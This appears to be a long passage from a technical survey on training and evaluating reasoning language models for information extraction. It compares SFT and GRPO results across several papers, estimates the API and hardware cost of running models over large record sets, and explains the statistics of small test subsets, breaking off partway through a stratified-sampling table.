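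A yes-or-no task can be rebalanced by giving a larger reward for one answer than for the other. *The Answer Lies Within* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did this in training a model to judge whether two sentences express the same relation. When the correct answer was yes, the model received 3 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. When it was no, the model received 1 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. This was meant to make up for the shortage of yes cases, which were about one in eight training examples.

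These weights should have almost no effect, however. GRPO compares answers to the same question, for which the truth is fixed, and a right answer scores 4 points more than a wrong one whether the truth is yes or no. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, so the size of that gap doesn't matter either. As long as every answer is readable, the scheme trains the model exactly as a plain right-or-wrong reward would. Changing the share of yes cases in the training data would shift the balance more directly.

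### ReasoningNER's stages and results

ReasoningNER has three stages. In the first, DeepSeek-R1 re-annotated sentences from an existing corpus, Pile-NER, writing a reasoning trace and a list of entities for each. Huang and colleagues discarded answers whose trace did not justify every entity, then had Qwen3-32B grade the remaining traces from 0 to 10 and kept the 45,787 examples that scored at least 9. In the second stage, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on these examples with SFT. In the third, they trained the model with GRPO on 4,703 examples from 20 public datasets, sampling 16 answers for each.

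The trained model averaged an F1 of 72.4 on seven test sets covering politics, music, science and other subjects. Qwen3-8B, the general reasoning model built on the same base, scored 65.4; a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 64.0; and GPT-4 scored 60.1. An ablation on a smaller model added or removed one ingredient at a time to find where the gain came from.

| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Average F1 |
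|---|---|
| No further training | 31.9 |
| SFT on the original Pile-NER labels | 40.3 |
| SFT on R1's labels, without traces | 60.6 |
| SFT on R1's labels, with traces | 63.0 |
| The same, followed by GRPO | 65.1 |

GRPO contributed 2.1 points of the 33.2-point gain, and it added 2.2 points on the 8-billion-parameter model. The largest gain, 20.3 points, came from replacing the labels, although the filtering also changed which sentences the model saw.

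### R2GRPO and LA-RL on scientific papers

Relations are harder to extract, and RL makes more difference for them. *Beyond path selection* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SciER, a set of 106 scientific papers with about 24,000 entities (tasks, methods and datasets) and 12,000 relations between them. SFT used the full training set, while RL used only 1,000 selected examples.

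Their method combines MimicSFT and R2GRPO. MimicSFT is SFT on examples in which a fixed reasoning template precedes the answer, so nobody has to write real reasoning traces. R2GRPO is GRPO with four rewards: for F1, for overlap with the gold spans, for citing evidence that appears in the text, and for reasoning that follows a rule. The last reward depends on wording such as "leads to", which a model could learn to insert without reasoning any better.

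| F1 | Entities, SciER | Relations, SciER | Entities, new papers | Relations, new papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 41.2 | 7.1 | 44.9 | 4.2 |
| SFT | 80.8 | 42.2 | 70.1 | 19.5 |
| Plain GRPO (F1 reward only) | 76.2 | 48.8 | 68.9 | 42.3 |
| MimicSFT | 81.7 | 56.0 | 73.7 | 50.7 |
| R2GRPO | 77.6 | 54.6 | 70.1 | 45.7 |
| MimicSFT, then R2GRPO | 84.4 | 66.8 | 77.8 | 55.1 |

The "new papers" come from a separate test set outside the training distribution. Plain GRPO, without any SFT on the task, did worse than SFT on entities but better on relations, and it more than doubled SFT's score on relations in the new papers. The full method scored 66.8 on SciER relations, compared with 62.3 for HGERE, the best specialised supervised model. HGERE scored higher on entities and on the new papers.

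Li and colleagues also gave the models up to 1,024 attempts at each of 50 difficult examples and kept the best answer. The models trained by RL stayed ahead of the untrained one throughout, whereas in Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments the base model caught up. One likely reason is that the untrained model did not know SciER's conventions, and more attempts alone would rarely produce answers that followed them.

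You, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *LA-RL*, started from the same Qwen model and added a self-correction step. The model writes a first extraction, labels its own errors from a fixed list (a missing relation, a wrong boundary, reversed entities and so on), then writes a revised extraction. To build the training examples, DeepSeek-V3 compared an untrained model's wrong answers with the gold ones and named the errors. After SFT on these examples came two GRPO stages on 1,000 examples. The first rewards the final answer:

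R = 1 × entity F1 + 2 × relation F1 + 0.5 × format.

The second adds the relation F1 of the first extraction, so that the model also learns to get it right at once.

On SciER relations, the SFT model scored 59.6, the first GRPO stage raised this to 64.6 and the second to 66.3. On new papers, the scores were 36.8, 46.6 and 56.7. But the "SFT" model was fine-tuned from a model already trained with R2GRPO, which scored 61.5 on SciER relations. The comparison therefore measures what further RL adds to a model that had already had some. The final model scored higher than the R2GRPO model by 4.8 points on SciER relations and 17.9 on new papers.

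The error labels matter less than the method's design suggests. A version that reviewed its answer in free text, without labels, scored 62.7 on SciER relations and 56.2 on new papers, against 66.3 and 56.7 for the full method, so nearly all the gain on new papers came from the rest of the training. LA-RL's plain-GRPO baseline scored only 37.0 on SciER relations, 12 points below Li and colleagues' figure for the same base model, so results for RL alone evidently depend a great deal on settings such as the length of training.

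### Extract-0 and the value of valid JSON

Godoy (2025), in *Extract-0*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to fill in JSON records from documents, for a total of $196. The training data were 280,128 synthetic examples drawn from scientific papers, Wikipedia and drug regulators' files. The reward is the average similarity between each field and its gold value, or zero if the JSON is invalid or lacks a required field. Scoring by similarity allows "ABC Corp" to match "ABC Corporation", but numbers are scored by relative difference, so a dose of 9 mg would lose little if the gold value were 10 mg.

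| Extract-0 on 1,000 held-out tasks | Mean reward | Valid JSON | Mean reward per valid record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.232 | 42.7% | 0.54 |
| After SFT | 0.507 | 79.9% | 0.63 |
| After SFT and GRPO | 0.573 | 89.0% | 0.64 |

The last column divides the first by the second. GRPO improved the content of valid records by only about 0.01, and nearly all of its gain came from producing more valid records. Constrained decoding might have achieved a similar gain without further training.

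Extract-0 beat GPT-4.1 (0.457) and o3 (0.464) on this benchmark, but it was trained with the benchmark score as its reward. The test tasks also come from the same generator as the training data. The generator recombines fields from the same passages, so some test tasks may share their source text with training examples.

### Whether RL works without SFT

The table shows the SFT and RL results side by side. All scores are F1 except Extract-0's reward, shown out of 100, and R1-RE's accuracy. The R2GRPO rows use MimicSFT as the SFT stage.

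| System and task | Before training | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningNER 1.7B, entities | 31.9 | 63.0 | – | 65.1 |
| Extract-0, JSON records | 23.2 | 50.7 | – | 57.3 |
| ChestPheNoT 3B, findings at another institution | 54.1 | 82.3 | – | 84.6 |
| R2GRPO, entities | 41.2 | 81.7 | 77.6 | 84.4 |
| R2GRPO, relations | 7.1 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 66.8 |
| LA-RL, event arguments | 16.7 | 29.5 | 31.8 | 48.3 |
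| R1-RE, relation labels, same dataset | 38.6 | 92.4 | 91.8 | – |
| R1-RE, relation labels, different dataset | 35.2 | 49.8 | 65.8 | – |

RL works without SFT on the task. In four of the five rows that allow the comparison, it scored within about four points of SFT or slightly above it. However, these models had all been instruction-tuned, so they could follow a prompt and give some right answers before RL, unlike R1-Zero, which started from a raw base model.

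SFT supplied 81 to 94% of the total gain in the first five rows, partly because it came first. On SciER relations, RL alone would have supplied about 80% of that gain. The two kinds of training produce much of the same improvement, so whichever comes second adds less. LA-RL's event extraction is the exception, with SFT supplying only 40% of the gain and the second GRPO stage supplying most of the rest. That stage both added a new reward and trained the model for longer, so its 15-point jump may not be due to the reward.

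Combining supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with RL worked best wherever SFT alone, RL alone and the combination were all tested. After SFT, the model produces some good answers for RL to reinforce. *SAKE* (2026) trains a model to recognise entities in text with images and to search for information about unfamiliar ones. Without the SFT stage, the model never searched.

Much of RL's apparently large advantage over SFT on unfamiliar data, seen in the last row, may come from writing out some reasoning, whichever method teaches it. For that row, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to label relations on one dataset and tested it on another with different relation types, whose definitions were in the prompt. The SFT data were pairs of sentences and labels without reasoning, while the RL model learned to compare the sentence with each definition in a reasoning trace. When Li and colleagues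 put a reasoning template into the SFT examples, SFT beat RL alone on new papers, by 50.7 to 45.7 on relations.

### Whether the trained model still needs its trace

Suppressing a model's trace after RL would directly test how much the trace contributes. The closest evidence compares separate models trained with and without a trace. In ReasoningNER, adding the trace to SFT gained 2.4 points. In Li and colleagues' MimicSFT, the template added only 0.9 points on SciER entities but 13.8 on relations, though some of the gain may come from training on several related tasks at once.

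The reasoning trace matters even less for extracting entities when labelled examples are plentiful. When Huang and colleagues trained and tested on the same 20 datasets, ReasoningNER averaged 85.2, and UniNER, which writes no trace, averaged 84.8. Yu and colleagues' models output only the record, but GRPO still improved their 3-billion-parameter model by 2.3 points on reports from another institution, though that gain was not statistically significant. It brought no improvement on reports from the hospital that supplied the training data.

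When a reasoning trace helps, it can probably be short. In Li and colleagues' training, answers grew longer and then shorter, and longer answers were not generally better. Guo, Shi and colleagues added a reward for using phrases that express the relation, divided by the length of the explanation. Responses shrank to 75–90 tokens, and F1 on one news dataset was 48.1, compared with 27.7 with the accuracy reward alone. ReasoningNER wrote more than 300 words to find the one name in a ten-word sentence about John Ashcroft, and Huang and colleagues list this verbosity as a main limitation.

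*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of school mathematics, notes that rewarding only the outcome also does not make the trace a valid derivation of the answer. Yu and colleagues' model instead copies the supporting sentences into the record, where a reader can check them.

### Wrong labels and new types

RL trains a model to match the gold labels even when they are wrong. Suppose a text names four people but the annotator marked only three. Under ReasoningNER's reward, an answer with all four has a precision of 0.75 and scores 9.57, while one that repeats the annotator's omission scores the full 11, so the update favours the omission. If such mistakes are scattered, the model may not find a pattern to copy, but if annotators make the same mistake consistently, the model learns it as part of the task.

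ChestPheNoT trained a 3-billion-parameter model on labels from CheXbert, an older program for labelling X-ray reports. On reports from the same hospital as the training data, CheXbert reached an F1 of 88.1 against human labels, and the model reached 84.2 both before and after GRPO. GRPO could not correct CheXbert's errors because it rewarded the model for agreeing with CheXbert. On reports from another institution, the model scored 84.6 and CheXbert 82.6, so a model can sometimes outperform the program that labelled its training data.

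Models transfer to unfamiliar types less well than one would expect from the averages. ReasoningNER's SFT model averaged 56.8 on the 20 datasets without training on them and 85.2 with it. On manufacturing terms, it scored 26.0 without that training and 82.4 with it. LA-RL, trained on scientific papers, raised relation F1 on two general datasets only from 33.8 to 35.5 and from 11.6 to 13.5.

Written definitions in the prompt help. When Adjali and colleagues removed the annotation guidelines from their event prompts, F1 fell from 30.8 to 22.6. Guo, Shi and colleagues found that RL raised a model's F1 from 9.3 to 31.8 on relations it had not seen in training. Precision rose from 5% to 38%, but recall fell from 53% to 27%.

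## What it costs to run a reasoning model over a test set

Most researchers reach large models through a developer's paid service, which charges one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes. The bill for a test set is

cost = D × Q × R × ( n_in × p_in + n_out × p_out ),

where D is the number of documents, Q the number of questions asked separately about each one, R the number of repeated runs, n_in and n_out the average input and output tokens per call, and p_in and p_out the prices per token. The output count includes the reasoning trace, even when the developer hides it.

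Each model splits text into tokens in its own way, so n_in depends on the model as well as the document. In tests for *Switchcraft* (2026), a system that picks a model for each request, Qwen-3.5-9B split the same prompts into about twice as many tokens as OpenAI's GPT models did.

### A worked bill for 4.8 million questions

Asking all 18 yes-or-no questions from the suicide study about each of its 267,804 records takes 267,804 × 18 = 4,820,472 calls per run. Suppose, using invented token counts, that each record has 1,000 tokens, each question with its definition has 200, and the model writes 800 tokens per call with thinking on and 10 with it off. With thinking on, the model would write about 3.9 billion tokens per run.

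The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens outside peak hours, and twice that at peak, according to Franzen (2026) of the technology news site VentureBeat. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a closed model for high-volume work such as classification and extraction, at $0.10 and $0.50. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, and users cannot turn off its thinking.

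| One run over all records | V4.1-Flash, on | V4.1-Flash, off | Haiku 5.5, on | Haiku 5.5, off | Opus 5.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question per call | $3,182 | $897 | $2,507 | $603 | $100,266 |
| The same, with batch discount | – | – | $1,253 | $301 | $50,133 |
| The same, with records cached | $2,512 | $227 | $2,104 | $200 | $83,234 |
| All 18 questions in one call | $667 | $214 | $525 | $147 | $20,996 |

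Anthropic's batch discount halves its prices for requests that can wait, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* also lists batch prices at half the standard rate. DeepSeek similarly charges less for requests sent off-peak. In early September 2026, its *Models & Pricing* defined peak time as seven hours a day on weekdays, so users who could wait could avoid peak prices entirely.

Caching lets a service reuse its earlier processing when several prompts begin with the same text. If every prompt starts with the record and ends with the question, the service processes the record in full once and reads it from the cache for the other 17 questions. With Haiku, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price, and each later read costs a tenth of the input price. Services often set a minimum length for cached text, so short records may not qualify.

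In this example, turning thinking on multiplies the output by 80 but the cheap models' bills by only about four, because nearly all the cost with thinking off comes from reading the records. *Switchcraft* reports a similar split, with input making up 58 to 86% of the cost for most models. Because caching lowers the cost of input, it cuts Haiku's bill by two thirds with thinking off but by only 16% with it on.

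The last row assumes that the model writes 3,000 tokens for all 18 questions together. If it instead reasoned for 800 tokens about each question, the output cost would stay the same and only the input cost would fall. Asking all the questions at once also changes the test, because a mistake early in the trace can affect several answers.

The total cost depends heavily on the length of the reasoning trace. Every extra 1,000 output tokens per call adds about $2,400 to the cost of running Haiku and $96,000 to the cost of running Opus. Running the test set five times multiplies the total by five.

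DeepSeek-R1 was more expensive per token. An early version of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists it at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, so the whole job would have cost about $11,600. But the 9,860 questions in the suicide study's test set would have cost only about $24, or $180 if R1 had written ten times as much. Price is therefore unlikely to be why the study tested R1 on only 924 of them. Hardware is a more likely reason when researchers have to run the model themselves, as they often do with confidential records.

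### Running the model on one's own hardware

DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer holds many alternative blocks and a small routing component picks a few for each token. As a result, it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different blocks. At one byte per parameter, R1 takes up 671 GB, more than the 640 GB in a server with eight 80 GB graphics processors. V4.1-Flash needs much less computation, using 8 billion parameters to read each token and 16 billion to write one, according to DeepSeek (2026), but it still has 552 billion parameters to store.

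*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) estimates that a server with eight Nvidia B300 processors costs $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance, or about $0.38 a minute. Dividing the cost per second by the tokens produced per second gives the cost per token. The result assumes that the server is always busy. A research group that uses it one week a month pays four times as much per token, and may find a paid service cheaper.

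Long outputs limit throughput because a model can read a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. Meanwhile, the server stores intermediate results for every token of every unfinished answer. A long trace takes up more of this memory and holds it for longer, so the server can work on fewer answers at once. If it handles B answers at a time and writes v tokens per second for each, it finishes

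B × v / n_out answers per second.

With invented values of B = 256 and v = 20, the model completes 6.4 answers per second at 800 output tokens each, so the 4.8 million calls take 8.7 days. At $0.38 a minute, the job costs about $4,800, more than it would at V4.1-Flash's off-peak price. With 10-token outputs, generating the answers would take under three hours, and processing the prompts would become the bottleneck. Longer outputs also explain why thinking slowed answers more than a hundredfold in the German tumour-coding study.

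Paid services also cap B, the number of simultaneous requests. In early September, DeepSeek allowed each user 2,500 for V4-Flash but only 500 for V4-Pro, its larger model. DeepSeek can also change which model a name refers to during a study. It announced that from 14 September 2026 it would send all requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash. Researchers who host a model themselves control which version they test.

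Groups without a server large enough for R1 often use a smaller substitute, which changes what they are testing. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 2.5 bits, R1 shrinks to about 210 GB, but the rounding shifts the probability of every token, and an early difference in a long trace can change everything that follows. Running the full and quantised versions on the same few hundred documents would show how often their labels differ. A distilled model is a bigger change because it is a different model that only imitates R1's answers.

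### What evaluators have paid

Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, disclosed some of its testing costs in 2025. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that OpenAI's o1 generated more than 44 million tokens on seven benchmarks and cost $2,767 to test, while GPT-4o generated about 5.5 million and cost $109. The company spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, or roughly $430 each, and about $2,400 on more than 80 other models, or roughly $30 each.

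o1 was expensive because it wrote eight times as many tokens as GPT-4o and each token cost six times as much. The price list in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives $60 per million output tokens for o1 and $10 for GPT-4o. At $60, o1's 44 million tokens come to $2,640, nearly the whole bill.

The difference in price per token between reasoning and non-reasoning models has since largely disappeared. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the premium for reasoning models fell from 83× to 0.51× within two quarters, and attributes the fall to competition from DeepSeek-R1. xAI's Grok 4.20 costs $2.50 per million output tokens with or without reasoning. Reasoning now costs more mainly because it uses more tokens.

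*The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) tested language models on a benchmark designed for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for jobs such as search and classification. Running Gemini 3 Flash over the whole benchmark cost $55.87, about three quarters of which paid for 14.3 million reasoning tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $3.16, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did not reason, cost $6.85. Across the models that reasoned heavily, reasoning tokens accounted for 28 to 81% of the cost.

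*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports the cost of using models to grade conversations, a classification task. The cost per thousand calls ranged from $0.27 for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning to $6.12 for GPT-5.4 at high effort. GPT-5.4 without reasoning cost $3.22, and the higher effort did not improve accuracy enough to justify the cost. Reasoning was not always longer at higher effort settings, as Gemini 3 Flash averaged 716 reasoning tokens per call at medium effort and 417 at high.

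Reasoning accounts for a larger share of the cost on harder material. Wani and colleagues found that it made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and similar subjects.

Agents, which take many steps per task, cost the most to evaluate. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. Repeating each attempt eight times to measure reliability would raise the cost to about $320,000. Extraction costs far less per item, but its cost also grows in proportion to the number of runs.

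### When the cheaper model costs more

A reasoning model with a lower listed price per token can cost more to run. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing eight reasoning models in pairs on nine tasks, for a total of 252 comparisons. In 21.8% of these, the model with the lower listed price (its input and output prices added together) cost more. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that a later version of the study, with 336 comparisons, found this in about one in three.

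Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more to run over all nine tasks. On one competition problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 wrote 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini wrote 11,749. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs without reasoning tokens, the average number of reversals per task, where the model with the lower listed price cost more, fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

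The most extreme gap was on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, where Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 despite its lower listed price. Chen and colleagues separately report a 6.2-fold gap "among models that all employ extended thinking", so Haiku 4.5 was apparently not using extended thinking in the 28-fold comparison. None of the nine tasks is extraction, but MMLU-Pro is relevant because its answers are as short as a label.

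Open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones in Nous Research's 2025 comparison, *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions. When asked which continent Brazil is on, an updated R1 wrote out the answer, double-checked it and discussed whether to mention the southern hemisphere. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is also open, only restated the question and answered it. The factual part of the test had only five questions, but the Brazil question is closer than a competition problem to an extraction question such as "does this note mention a fall?"

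A short pilot can estimate the cost of a full run if it includes enough documents to catch the expensive ones. Chen and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens could vary by up to 9.7 times between runs of the same question. Moon ran Claude Sonnet 5 five times on each of 30 competition problems at high effort. The median call cost $0.042, the mean $0.080 and the most expensive $0.59. Multiplying the median by the number of calls would have given only about half the actual cost.

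Cost also depends on the reasoning effort setting. Moon found that GPT-5.6 models default to medium effort and Claude Fable 5 to high, so two papers that both report using default settings may have run their models at different effort levels. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on legal documents, ran Claude Haiku and OpenAI's Luna without reasoning but OpenAI's Astra at high effort, and cost differences in such a study reflect both the model and the setting.

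### Spending fewer tokens

The simplest way to reduce the cost is to turn thinking off. Ma and colleagues did this with a dummy thinking block, which cut output by a factor of 2.0 to 5.1 across their benchmarks but usually lowered first-attempt accuracy somewhat.

Another option is a token budget, which cuts the trace off at a set length and makes the model answer. With a budget of about 700 tokens on a school mathematics competition, Ma and colleagues' model scored 51.3 with thinking off and 28.9 with it on, where the trace had used up the budget before reaching an answer. At around 3,500 tokens, the model scored higher on its first attempt with thinking on. With a tight budget, turning thinking off is probably better than interrupting it.

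Some models have a setting for shorter reasoning, which avoids cutting a trace off in the middle. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the effort setting goes up to 100, and values of 60 to 80 keep most of the accuracy while using well under half the tokens.

A more selective approach is to reason only when the model is unsure. *Think or Not?* (2025) tested two versions. In gated thinking, the model first judges whether a question needs long reasoning. In adaptive thinking, software pauses the trace after each step, reads the probability p of each possible answer, and computes the average uncertainty

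H = −(1/k) Σ p log₂ p,

where k is the number of answers. It stops the trace when H is at most α × 0.53, where α is a setting between 0 and 1, and 0.53 is the largest value that −p log₂ p can take. For a yes-or-no question with α = 0.1, the limit is 0.053. A model that gives "yes" 90% has H = 0.23 and continues, while one that gives it 99% has H = 0.04 and stops.

The table shows accuracy and average output tokens for the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The adaptive figures for the last four tasks use α = 0.1, the strictest setting tested on them.

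| Task | Full thinking | No thinking | Gated | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (hard mathematics) | 56.7%, 9,528 | 22.7%, 2,322 | 53.3%, 7,705 | 57.3%, 4,765 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1%, 719 | 93.2%, 253 | 94.2%, 297 | 96.0%, 356 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 81.1%, 952 | 68.0%, 209 | 77.1%, 245 | 79.4%, 521 |
| MuSR (reasoning over stories) | 50.8%, 816 | 44.7%, 153 | 46.3%, 306 | 50.0%, 568 |
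| ProntoQA (logic) | 98.8%, 622 | 96.2%, 242 | 98.4%, 433 | 99.6%, 544 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 83.9%, 448 | 81.0%, 102 | 80.9%, 105 | 84.5%, 136 |

Adaptive thinking kept or slightly improved accuracy on four of the six tasks, and it used 70% fewer tokens than full thinking on CommonsenseQA. *Think or Not?* suggests that the small losses on MMLU-Pro and MuSR may come from the model being distilled rather than trained by RL, but did not test this. Wani and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the accuracy gained by thinking, in percentage points, by the factor by which output grows. The result for this model is 8.3 on AIME and 0.67 on CommonsenseQA. They treat anything above 1 as efficient, though the right threshold depends on how much a percentage point is worth to the user.

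In their own tests, Wani and colleagues found that reasoning was most useful on tasks where each step constrains the next, and least useful where the model mainly had to recall facts. It was also useful for following complicated instructions, which fits the earlier evidence that a reasoning trace helps with long annotation guidelines.

Adaptive thinking has drawbacks for extraction. It needs access to token probabilities and control over the trace, so it suits open models. It also relies on the model's confidence, and reasoning often makes wrong answers as confident as right ones, as the safety classifiers showed. The software would stop early on those errors. With QwQ-32B, a value of α that stopped reasoning too early cut accuracy on ProntoQA from nearly 100% to 71.6%, so researchers should choose α on labelled examples outside the test set.

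A simpler version runs every document with thinking off, then repeats only the uncertain ones with thinking on. If a fifth of the calls in the worked bill needed a second pass, V4.1-Flash would cost about $1,530, roughly half the price of using thinking on every call. Shortening the traces enough to cut V4.1-Flash's output by 70%, as on CommonsenseQA, would also only halve its bill, because the service still charges for reading the records.

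### How fast the cost of a given result falls

These bills reflect prices in late 2026, which may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Cheaper chips, more efficient software, smaller models that match older large ones, and models that learn to reason more concisely all contribute. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reaching about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Because GPT-5.2 costs more per token, the total cost fell about threefold over those eight months.

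Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, gives a much wider range for the annual fall in price, from 9-fold to 900-fold. Epoch AI's estimate is the safer guide for reasoning models, since Epoch AI warns that its earlier work on price trends did not account for them. It also says that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small distilled models, so the real decline could be slower. Cottier adds that testing the newest capabilities thoroughly could still cost millions of dollars a year, even if using them soon becomes cheap.

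For extraction, the falling cost matters more than the high price of the newest models. With the token counts assumed above, the 4.8 million questions would have cost about $11,600 with R1 in early 2025 and $3,182 with the much stronger V4.1-Flash in September 2026. But researchers cannot confirm an R1 result with a cheaper successor. Repeating an R1 study exactly still requires R1's weights and a server large enough to hold them.

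## What a small test subset can and cannot show

Researchers who cannot run a reasoning model on all their data usually run it on a subset, as in the suicide study by Wang and colleagues and the German tumour-coding study, *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*. A small subset can reveal a large difference between two models but will usually miss a small one. Researchers can use basic statistics to calculate in advance how large a difference a subset is likely to detect.

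### How wide the error bar is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from an unlimited pool of similar items. If a model gets a share s of n items right, the standard error of that share is

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ),

and the 95% confidence interval runs from s − 1.96 × SE to s + 1.96 × SE. For recall, n counts only the positives. A recall of 80% on 50 positives is therefore uncertain by 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.11, or about 11 points either way. Getting that down to 5 points takes about 246 positives, and 2 points takes about 1,537. R1's subset of the suicide data had 3 to 43 positives per circumstance, so most of its separate recall figures are uncertain by 10 points or more.

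The precision of a subset score depends much more on the number of items tested than on their share of the full set. If the aim is only to estimate the score on a fixed full set of N items, testing n of them without replacement multiplies the standard error by √((N − n) / (N − 1)). This factor is about 0.95 when a tenth of the data is tested, so 200 items from a set of 2,000 give nearly the same error bar as 200 items from a set of two million.

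The formula is unreliable when a score is close to 0% or 100%. R1 flagged none of the 39 negative records for family relationship problems, which gives a false positive rate (FPR) of zero and an error bar of zero width. But a model with a true FPR of 7% would have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes on 39 negative records. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in n trials are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3/n.

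Extraction data also tend to come in groups, because one document supplies many questions or entities. A model that misreads a document may get ten fields wrong at once, so ten fields from one document carry less information than ten fields from ten documents. On DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Researchers should therefore use the document as the unit for both sampling and error bars.

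### The same items, compared pair by pair

The tumour-coding study compared thinking-on results from a tenth of the data with thinking-off results from all of it. If that tenth happened to be easier than the rest, thinking would look more effective than it is. The researchers already had thinking-off answers for the same descriptions, so they could have compared the two modes on identical items without running the model again.

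Running both models on the same items also allows a sharper test. Here are invented results for 200 records.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 152 | 8 |
| Model A wrong | 20 | 20 |

Model A scores 80% and model B 86% on the same 200 records. McNemar's test uses only the 28 records on which exactly one model was right. If the models were equally good, each of those 28 would be equally likely to favor either model, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed 20 to 8, in either direction, would be 3.6%. A test that treats the scores as if they came from different records gives 11%, so it would miss the difference. McNemar's test can also compare recall, using only the positive records, and FPR, using only the negative ones.

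F1 needs another method, because it is a ratio of pooled counts and no single record has an F1 of its own. The bootstrap handles this by resampling:

1. Draw as many documents as the subset contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute both models' F1 on that draw, and the difference between them.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

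Both models' answers for each document must stay together, or the pairing is lost. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) uses both methods to compare two OpenAI models on 552 agent tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a gap of 5.3 points with an interval from 1.6 to 8.9. Leaving out one of the five groups of tasks cut the gap to 3.4 points, which was no longer significant at the 5% level.

### Sixteen tests at once

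Testing 16 facts separately creates 16 chances of finding a false difference between two models. If the models are equally good on every fact and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^16 = 0.56. Tests on overlapping records are not independent, which changes the probability but doesn't remove the problem.

Holm's procedure corrects for this. It sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/16 (about 0.003), the next below 0.05/15, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either correction to every comparison the user ran.

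Some of these tests have too few positives to reach significance. The addiction category in R1's subset had three positive records. Even if one model had found all three and the other none, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25. For a recall difference to reach the 5% level, the models must differ on at least six positives, even if all the differences favor the same model. Passing Holm's first threshold for 16 tests requires at least ten. It is safer to name one pooled comparison in advance as the main test and treat the results for separate facts as leads to follow up.

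### From a balanced sample to real records

A half-positive test set, like the one in the suicide study, supplies enough cases of a rare fact but inflates precision. Recall and FPR carry over to real records, provided that the sampled positives and negatives are typical, so precision can be recalculated from them. If r is recall, f is the FPR and π is the prevalence,

precision = πr / ( πr + (1 − π)f ).

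The invented example below starts with 90% precision and 60% recall, then applies the same error rates to records where the fact is rare.

| | Balanced sample | Real records |
|---|---|---|
| Positive records | 150 | 100 |
| Negative records | 150 | 9,900 |
| Positives found | 90 | 60 |
| Negatives wrongly flagged | 10 | 660 |
| Precision | 90% | 8% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.15 |

A prevalence of 1% is realistic because ten of the 18 circumstances in the suicide data appear in fewer than 1% of the training records.

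The corrected precision is uncertain because it depends almost entirely on 10 false alarms among 150 negatives. The 95% interval for that FPR is about 4% to 12%, so real-world precision could be anywhere from 5% to 14%. Studies of rare facts therefore need many more negatives than a balanced sample provides. Measuring an FPR of 0.5% to within 0.25 percentage points takes about 3,100 negatives. If researchers pick only negatives that contain a misleading keyword, the FPR will be higher than on ordinary records and the corrected precision will be too low.

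### Sampling in strata and weighting the results

Stratified sampling is a more general way to get enough rare cases. The researcher divides the documents into groups, samples some groups more heavily than others, and weights each sampled document by the number of documents it represents. The balanced sample is a special case in which the documents are grouped by true label.

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 notes and wants to know how well a model detects falls. A keyword search for "fall", "fell" and "slip" finds 1,000 notes.

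| Group | Notes | Sampled | Weight | TP | FN | FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
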